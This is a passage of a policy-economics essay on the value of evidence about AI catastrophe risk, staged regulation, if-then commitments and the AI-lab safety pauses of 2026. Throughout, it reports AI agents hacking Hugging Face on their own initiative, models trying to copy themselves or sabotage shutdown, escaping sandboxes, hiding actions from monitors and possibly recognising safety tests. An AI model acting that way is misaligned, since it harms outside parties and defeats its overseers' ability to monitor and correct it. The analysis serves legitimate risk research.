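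The evidence from RepliBench and METR falls short of that. RepliBench showed no credible threat, and METR concluded that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust, which is close to a "no" on the third ability. During the July attack, agents showed some of the second ability by using computing resources that belonged to a customer of an outside cloud company. But METR's agreed questions didn't include whether the agents could copy themselves or survive a shutdown. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the attack stopped after Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

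In other experiments, models have attempted these things in artificial settings. Futurism, a news site, mentions one in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that its operators would shut it down, and others in which models sabotaged attempts to switch them off. These experiments are evidence about what models will try, but the crux is whether they would succeed against people trying to stop them.

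Another question from the 2023 debate was whether, by 2030, an AI system that cost at least $10 million would seek power and developers would then try to disable or destroy it. This may be closer to a "yes", because hacking on its own initiative counts as seeking power, and the agents in July did that. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use the internal model most involved. If OpenAI withdrew the model because of the attack, a judge might count that as disabling it. The median sceptic expected a "yes" to raise the risk of existential catastrophe only to 0.2%, which wouldn't justify even the cheap policy.

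The sceptics' main prediction was that their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. This can't be tested yet because evaluators haven't reported finding them. If they do, the sceptics might not all raise their estimates much. One gave the finding a 15% chance and expected it to raise his estimate from about 0.20% to 0.22%. Another argued that the abilities needn't lead to harm, and that the news would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

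The concerned group's median estimate would be 25% after the finding, the same as at the start of the project, so as a group they seemed to treat it as no evidence. Going by the medians, the sceptics treated the finding as about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean that danger was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

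People may also be unable to predict their own reactions. Rosenberg and colleagues twice asked the concerned group what they would estimate the risk to be after two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The median answer was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because governments had started to take notice.

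The decision-maker can use the groups' forecasts without relying on their predicted reactions. She could take the median sceptic's 1% as the finding's probability if the sceptics are right, and the median concerned participant's 25% as its probability if the concerned group is right. The likelihood ratio is then 25, and the finding would raise her estimate to 19.2%. If 2030 passes without the finding, her estimate would fall to 8.7%. She would adopt the costly policy in both cases. But for the policy that costs 30, knowing before she decides whether the finding will appear is worth about 1.1% of a year's world output.

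### From today's models to later ones

A test gives evidence about the model that took it, but the models that could cause a catastrophe may work differently or have abilities that make old safeguards useless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's results carry over to those models, and that if they don't, a model passes today's test 95% of the time whichever account is true. The good test, which a dangerous model passes 10% of the time, is then worth 0.5 instead of 5.8. If the chance that results carry over is much below 50%, the test is worth nothing for deciding on the costly policy.

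Whether a catastrophe happens also depends on how people respond, which no test of a model can measure. Lohn cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. The figure is precise, but the simulations had two rival powers, as in the Cold War around 1960, while today's world has several. Nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to an AI's advice. Lohn also cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but says experts still don't know when a model would engage in it or what society would do about it. He thinks studies like these turn a little of our ignorance into measurable chance, with most of that work still to be done.

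### Who decides what to publish

Companies own the most advanced models, so they largely control which results outsiders see. Selective publication can weaken evidence even if every published result is accurate. Suppose a company runs ten independent versions of the good test and publishes one pass. On the high-risk account, the chance of at least one pass in ten is 65%, so the published pass lowers the decision-maker's estimate only to 7.9%, and she keeps the costly policy. Had she known that the company ran the test only once and the model passed, her estimate would have been 2.0%.

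Alarming results can have a similar problem. Anthropic said that a preview version of its model Claude Mythos had escaped from a closed test environment and gained access to the internet, and Futurism dismissed the company's warnings as hype. If a company gains attention by announcing that its product is dangerous, it might make the announcement whether or not the product is dangerous. The announcement is then weaker evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio closer to one, but an outside investigation of the escape could still be informative.

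METR discloses the limits of its access. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave METR's 2026 assessment without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also remove private details, and METR noted a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A reader of the report's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

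The July investigation had similar terms. OpenAI set the dates it covered, could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data when they said the first set was incomplete. METR says it knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A government could remove that worry by making such inquiries compulsory, which would also make a company's silence easier to interpret.

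### Studies that lead to repairs

A defender of this research can reply that its main purpose is to make AI systems safer, so we shouldn't judge it only by how much it changes $p$. The July attack revealed that agents could communicate when they shouldn't have been able to, and that a benchmark contained impossible tasks. OpenAI can fix both problems without knowing whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%.

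The reply is right, and the running example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a study doesn't change the decision-maker's estimate, but leads to a repair that removes one hundredth of the risk. Even if she has already adopted the costly policy, the repair is worth about 1.8% of a year's world output. The test that a dangerous model passes 60% of the time was worth nothing to her as information, but it would still catch such a model 40% of the time, and the developers could then try to correct the model.

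However, a test can become weaker evidence if developers also use it to fix a model. If they train the model until it passes, it may have become safe or may have learned to recognise the test. Suppose that after this training the model would have a 99% chance of passing if the low-risk account is right and a 90% chance if the high-risk account is right. A pass would then lower her estimate only from 10.05% to 9.6%. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training, although a model that learns to recognise one test may recognise others like it. They can also keep a model's written reasoning useful as evidence by not training on it. OpenAI tries to do this, according to METR, and the investigators relied largely on its models' reasoning to work out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

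## When is it better to decide in stages?

In the running example, all the studies finish before the decision-maker has to choose. In practice, evidence about AI arrives over years, and any danger continues in the meantime. She can adopt the costly policy today on her present estimate, wait for a better one, or take a cheaper temporary step and settle the rest later. Deciding in stages is worthwhile if what she learns between stages is worth more than what she loses by delaying.

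### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing wild land. A government that leaves a wilderness alone can still develop it later, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has been developed. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth in its natural state, it has an extra reason to wait. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in 1974. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. The OECD calls Arrow and Fisher's version "quasi-option value", meaning the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment.

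The costly policy resembles the development if the decision-maker can't recover the 15 once she has spent it. Adopting it now has an expected gain of 5.1. If she first waits to learn which account is right, she will adopt it only on the high-risk account, but by then it may protect less, because part of the dangerous period has already passed. If the delay forfeits a fraction $f$ of the protection, her expected gain from waiting is

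$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(40(1-f) - 15\big) = 12.5 - 20f.$$

This is more than 5.1 if $f$ is below 37%. If she waits for the study that is right 80% of the time, her expected gain is about $8.5 - 16f$, and the limit falls to 21%.

How long she can wait therefore depends on when the danger comes. If it is spread evenly over the next 75 years, she could wait almost 28 years for a perfect answer, or 16 years for the 80% study. If it all comes within the next ten years, the limits are 3.7 years and 2.1 years. Two people with the same estimate of $p$ can disagree about waiting just because one expects the danger sooner.

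Economists also use a second measure of option value, which Dixit and Pindyck developed for investment decisions. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if one waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure is the net value of waiting. Suppose the delay forfeits 30% of the protection. If she waited and learned nothing, the policy's expected benefit would fall to 14.1, less than its cost, so she would not adopt it and would gain nothing. If she waited and got a perfect answer, she would expect to gain 6.5. The quasi-option value is therefore 6.5, but this overstates the case for delay because she gives up the 5.1 she would expect to gain by acting now. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference, 1.4.

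### Buying time

While she waits for the answer, she may be able to use a holding measure, a temporary step that stops the danger from growing, such as a short freeze on training larger models. Suppose it costs 3 and preserves all of the costly policy's protection. With a perfect answer, she then expects to gain $12.5 - 3 = 9.5$, nearly twice as much as by adopting the policy now. With the 80% study, she expects to gain 5.5, only slightly more than by adopting the policy now.

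Half the time, the high-risk account will turn out to be right, and she will adopt the policy she could have adopted at the start. Critics will then say that the holding measure wasted 3, but the measure, like a study, has to be judged by all the results that were possible when she chose it.

### Which choices can be undone?

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, only the development is irreversible, but with AI, every option may have consequences that nobody can undo. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Delay can also have irreversible consequences. If AI would have led to a cure, releasing the AI later doesn't help patients who died waiting.

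Regulation can also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy, like environmental damage, may be irreversible, for example when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue for keeping as many options open as possible if transformative AI is coming. They warn that acting too early may lock in badly designed rules, and that acting too late may leave a government unable to govern the technology effectively.

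In the running example, the best first step depends on how much of the policy's cost can be recovered by repealing it. Suppose the decision-maker adopts the costly policy now, gets a perfect answer soon afterwards, and can recover half of the cost through repeal. If the low-risk account is right, she repeals the policy, recovering 7.5 and giving up a benefit of 0.2. The option to repeal raises her expected gain from 5.1 to 8.75. If repeal recovered more than 60% of the cost, adopting the policy now would be better than the holding measure.

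| Plan | Expected gain with a perfect answer | Expected gain with the 80% study |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way to recover the cost | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Adopt now, with half the cost recoverable | 8.75 | 5.1 |
| Wait, forfeiting 10% of the protection | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Wait, forfeiting 30% of the protection | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Holding measure that costs 3 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

The right to repeal is worth nothing with the 80% study, because a low-risk result lowers her estimate only to 4.1%. At that probability the policy still has a benefit of 8.2, more than the 7.5 she would get back by repealing the policy. A sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, is therefore useful only if most of the policy's cost is still unspent when the evidence comes in, or if the evidence is very good.

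### Learning doesn't always favour caution

The irreversibility effect is not always a reason to be more careful now, although people often cite it as one. The climate economists Alistair and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), and Charles Kolstad, in work from the same decade, showed that the prospect of learning can justify smaller cuts in emissions today. One reason is that money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover. Another is that a government can make larger cuts later if it learns they are necessary.

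An invented example illustrates the second reason. A country should ideally cut 10 units of emissions over two decades. Cutting $x$ units in one decade costs $x^2$. Falling short by $s$ units causes damage of either zero or $2s^2$, with equal probability. If the country won't find out which before the two decades end, its best plan is to cut 3.3 units in each decade. If it will find out after the first decade, it should cut only 2.5 units in that decade, because it can respond later. It then cuts 5 more if the damage is real and none if it isn't.

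*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. It holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible. For AI, the climate result suggests that the prospect of learning is a weaker reason for strict rules today if a government could still tighten its rules quickly after bad news.

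### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman apply these ideas to the adoption of AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, each sector that has already switched has some chance of being unable to switch back. Society learns only from the passage of time, however many sectors are using the technology. If $\mu$ is the probability that there will be a disaster, and a disaster that is coming arrives at rate $\lambda$, then each quiet year lowers $\mu$ according to

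$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

In the numerical example, $\mu$ starts at 20% and $\lambda$ is 5% a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

A sector should switch when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck. In the numerical example, the condition is

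$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

Here $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the sector's output with the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the technologies' growth rates, $\rho$ is the discount rate, $\eta$ is the chance of being unable to switch back, and $\delta$ is the damage as a multiple of output. Adoption should start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, and speed up as years pass without one. With a discount rate of 4%, damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year.

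If the technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The model's most surprising result is that a better technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes getting stuck with it worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters less.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed growth and discount rates. The condition divides the lasting damage by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so the loss equals about 71 years of current damage at 2.6% growth and 500 years at 3.8%. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, and faster growth then justifies faster adoption.

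The model supports regulation even without the growth result. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt too early, and possibly in the wrong order. For example, AI that generates disinformation could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax slows adoption but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date, can always improve on leaving firms alone.

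### Learning by use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that regulators may learn very little just by waiting. In his two-period model, harm can come to light only if people use AI, and wider use in the first period makes them more likely to discover the harm before the second. He contrasts this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which researchers may find the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

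Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody can learn anything, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If she can learn by using it and withdraw it later, she should adopt it fully as long as the chance is below about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, she accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. (The 2024 version of the paper has a sign error in this formula, which would put the limit at 61%. By the model's own pay-offs, adopting at 50% would lose money.)

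In Gans's model, a planner who can't withdraw AI once people have adopted it will choose partial adoption in the first period if she can learn from its use. When the chance of harm is 20%, she adopts AI at about 69% of full scale, though she would adopt it fully if she couldn't learn. When the chance is 27%, she runs an experiment at about 45% of full scale instead of never adopting it.

| How regulators learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
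|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower if the planner is optimistic, faster if she is pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if she is optimistic, no change if she is pessimistic |

The two papers disagree about caution mainly because they disagree about where knowledge comes from. Gans thinks learning in the lab works well for products such as drugs and buildings, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, lists misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he recommends small-scale experiments, while the damage can still be limited, instead of a pause.

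Gans's argument is persuasive for harms of that kind, but it doesn't carry over easily to catastrophes. If the damage were a thousand times the benefit and nobody could reverse adoption, the planner in his model should adopt AI only if the chance of harm was around one in a thousand or less. Gans has also argued that rules applied after the fact, especially liability for harm, do better than advance restrictions in many situations, but this can't be true of extinction because nobody would be left to enforce the rules.

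The line between the lab and real use is also less clear for AI than for drugs. The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outside company during a test, before anyone considered whether to adopt the system.

### Speed limits

Regulators may not know which kind of learning they face. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo argued in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that it is often impossible to say in advance what an industry will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn at all. Their later model, in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), includes both learning by waiting and learning by doing. In it, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad.

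Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period and changes as public information arrives. To set it, the regulator works out the path she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and knew only what is public. The firm can follow that path or go slower. It may go slower because it has learned something discouraging, or because it wants to be able to stop later if bad news comes. Since the firm favors the technology more than society does, society also gains whenever the firm prefers to hold back. The outcome is therefore never worse than under direct control, and the firm's private knowledge can make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee.

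They also show that the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that a regulator would never want to replace later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This matters when deciding in stages because a firm that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new ones.

The theorem specifies the form a policy should take, but not how strict it should be. The regulator still has to calculate her preferred path, which depends on how likely she thinks it is that the technology is dangerous. A sceptic and a concerned forecaster could therefore both accept the theorem and set very different limits. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That version dates from about six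 weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What happens during a pause

In these models, waiting is useful mainly because people learn how dangerous the technology is, but it can also give researchers time to make it safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling. She also wants to promise that development will never fall more than a year behind schedule, so that a rival can't take the lead. She must make both promises before she knows how productive safety research is.

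Gan takes his numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are one group's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, development takes 18 months from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety. The whole task therefore takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months the company has. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

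Gan also describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so that path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the company puts the rest into safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

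The timing of a pause matters a lot in this scenario. A month's pause at the start adds only about 0.2 percentage points of risk from the model already in use, while a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. By the end, keeping the newest model running for another month carries about a 45% chance of catastrophe. A pause then would have almost no later risk to reduce, because Gan assumes that the danger ends when development is complete.

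Gan reruns the scenario with the chance of catastrophe at 25%, 10% and 5%, tightening the ceiling in proportion, and the policies need safety research to be equally productive in each case. To find out whether the two promises are compatible, a government would then need to learn how well safety research works, and a better estimate of $p$ wouldn't help.

### When the evidence comes too late

Deciding in stages fails if the decisive evidence is the catastrophe itself, or arrives too late for anyone to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. The dilemma is sharpest for existential catastrophe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society survives the disaster and switches back to the old technology where it can. Nobody could do that after an extinction,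 so people can only ever observe that it hasn't happened yet.

Seeing years pass without a catastrophe is worth very little to the decision-maker. Suppose the high-risk account's 20% risk is spread evenly over 75 years. After ten years without a catastrophe, her confidence in that account should fall only from 50% to 49.3%. Even surviving all 75 years would lower it only to 44%, because the chance of survival under that account is 80%. Her confidence would have to fall below about 37% for her to drop the costly policy, so no period of survival would be enough on its own.

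Lesser accidents can be more informative. Suppose the chance of a serious but limited AI disaster in any year is 5% if the high-risk account is right and 1% if the low-risk account is right. About 13 years without one would bring her estimate below 7.5%. If the danger is spread evenly over 75 years, that wait is acceptable because it forfeits about 17% of the protection. If the danger all falls within the next 20 years, the wait forfeits about two thirds of the protection, and she should act now.

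Defenders of deciding in stages can reply that she doesn't have to wait for disasters. Tests and experiments on models may distinguish the two accounts earlier, and a holding measure can limit the damage in the meantime. This reply is good if the early evidence differs between the accounts and the holding measure works. In the running example, with a holding measure that costs 3 and preserves all the protection, the evidence must point to the correct account at least 78% of the time for the plan to beat adopting the policy now. With perfect evidence, the measure must preserve at least 78% of the protection. If both are imperfect, the requirements are stricter. Evidence that is right 90% of the time and a measure that preserves 90% of the protection together yield 5.7, slightly more than the 5.1 from adopting the policy now. If the measure preserves only 80%, they yield 3.9.

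The evidence must also arrive in time. Suppose the holding measure works fully but can last only three years, and researchers may have a perfect answer by then. If they don't, she has to decide on her original estimate and has given up the 3 for nothing. The plan is better than acting now only if the chance of a perfect answer within three years is above about 41%. Few people who have followed the debate over AI risk would be that confident of getting one.

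A government can improve these odds by preparing before it knows whether it will need to act. *Radical Optionality* argues that building the capacity to govern AI is justified for both optimists and pessimists. In the example, suppose that having trained inspectors and legal powers already in place would raise the share of protection that the holding measure preserves from 70% to 90%. At 70%, the decision-maker would do better to adopt the costly policy at once, even if a perfect answer were on its way. At 90%, she would do better to use the holding measure while she waits for the answer, with an expected gain of 7.5. The preparation would therefore be worth 2.4% of a year's world output to her.

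## Do decision-makers act on new evidence when it arrives?

Every value calculated so far assumes that the decision-maker acts on what she learns. A government or a company may not. Suppose an institution facing the costly policy has an even chance of responding to a perfect answer about the baseline probability, and otherwise carries on with its original plan. Its expected gain is 12.5 if it responds and 5.1 if it doesn't, or 8.8 on average. That is only 3.7 more than it would expect without the answer, half of the 7.4 that the answer was worth before. In general, if $s$ is the chance of a response,

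$$\text{value to the institution} = s \times \text{value if it always responds}.$$

The study that is right 80% of the time likewise falls from 3.4 to 1.7.

The value of new evidence also depends on which findings the institution can respond to. On its present estimate it would adopt the costly policy, so new evidence helps only if it could lead the institution to drop that policy. A government that tightens its rules after bad news but never relaxes them would therefore gain nothing from studying the risk before this decision. The same government could benefit from studying the risk before deciding on the policy that costs 30, because it would reject that policy today and only bad news could change its mind.

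Acting on the answer matters even more when an institution decides in stages, because the holding measure costs 3 whether or not anyone acts. Suppose a perfect answer is coming. If an unresponsive institution would adopt the costly policy anyway, the holding measure is better than adopting the policy at once only if $s$ is above 41%. If it would instead let the holding measure lapse and do nothing, $s$ must be above 65%.

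### Promising a response in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated piece of evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

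People who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a promise, because each can think its expected cost about right for the danger they foresee. Suppose a government promised to adopt the costly policy if evaluators found models able to spread and survive on their own. In the 2023 debate, the median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance and so would expect the promise to cost 0.15% of a year's world output, while the median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would expect a cost of 3.75%.

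In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger for action, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. Once a model reaches the tripwire, the company may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't do this shouldn't keep the model.

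Somebody must also be able to test whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal test would ask novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that test. Companies mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with the response starting when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability. His later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six abilities that might deserve such promises.

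Setting the threshold for action in advance makes it harder to move later. Suppose the decision-maker plans to adopt the policy that costs 30 if the 80% study finds that the risk is high. That result would raise her estimate to 16.0%, just above the break-even point of 15%. By then an election may be near or a rival may have pulled ahead, and whoever has to pay for the policy will be looking for reasons to doubt the study. If they persuade her to require an estimate of 17%, she rejects the policy, and a study that was worth about 1.0 becomes worthless. Proof of the high-risk account would have raised her estimate to 20%, so she would still have adopted the policy. Setting the threshold in advance therefore matters most when the evidence is moderate, as it usually is in research on AI.

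A promise can also bind someone to a mistake. Cooke and colleagues found that better climate satellites could do harm if governments had already committed themselves to an unsuitable response. An automatic trigger can be imperfect and still do better than discretion. For the policy that costs 30, an institution that has discretion and uses a perfect answer only half the time gets a value of 2.5 from it. An automatic trigger that fires 90% of the time if the high-risk account is right does better than that, as long as it fires less than about 13% of the time if the low-risk account is right.

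*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models have already met the conditions for a pause that people would have written in 2020, such as behaviour that looks deceptive, so companies should pause now. The post is right that people quickly get used to warnings. But both accounts of the risk predict some deceptive behaviour, so it would have been a poor trigger for a pause in 2020 as well.

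### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic published one of the first sets of if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

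Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post that day. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its case was weak because it was uncertain itself. It also thought that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve.

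Competition was another reason. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy replaces the pledge with nonbinding public goals, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy to Version 3.4 by 8 July.

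Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers agreed with the critics, and that some now gave no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where he works on the policy's design, according to his page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

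Anthropic is right that a promise is hard to keep if no test can show whether its condition has been met. But a company can leave a buffer by adding safeguards before it is sure they are needed. Anthropic did this from May 2025, when it couldn't tell whether models had passed a threshold, at what it calls reasonable cost. It withdrew the pledge before it faced a threshold where compliance might have meant stopping while its rivals continued. Karnofsky's proposal had also allowed for that situation, with "escape clauses" that would release a company if a rival without such commitments came close to building better models.

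Most of the value of a better estimate of $p$ comes from decisions about expensive measures, such as a long pause. A company that keeps its promises only while they are affordable will break them when such measures are needed, which reduces the benefit of improving the estimate.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its rule and has reached a threshold that triggers it. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company can release it, and a Critical model must have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

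On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold for critical capabilities, the first model to do so. Among other things, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

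The first half of the commitment worked well. OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule the ability out, more than three weeks before it was sure. The second half is weaker, because OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are sufficient. In the same post, it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Part of its evidence was a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, unless Astra had learned to recognise tests of this kind. OpenAI had based the test on the Hugging Face attack and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions.

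It is also unclear who at OpenAI was applying the rule. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The pauses of 2026

The decision on Astra was one of several times in the second half of 2026 that a leading company stopped or delayed work for safety reasons.

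| Company and month | What it had learned | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Rule or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Discretion |
| OpenAI, August | Astra might have Critical cyber abilities | Work on Astra without stricter controls, and parts of its release | Several weeks | Rule, with discretion over when safeguards sufficed |
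| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached outside organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Discretion |
| OpenAI, September | A research model had reached the internet | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Discretion |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's public release | Beyond the planned date in October | Discretion, under its safety standards |
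| Anthropic, November | No incident; it wanted higher standards | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Discretion |

The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so the July attack did not automatically trigger a response from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. While training was paused, it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

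The September pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had strengthened security across its research systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to work on escaping from its restricted systems, and the agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI therefore gained new evidence during a pause it had begun in response to earlier evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

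The finding about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI cited the model as one it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. By then OpenAI required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

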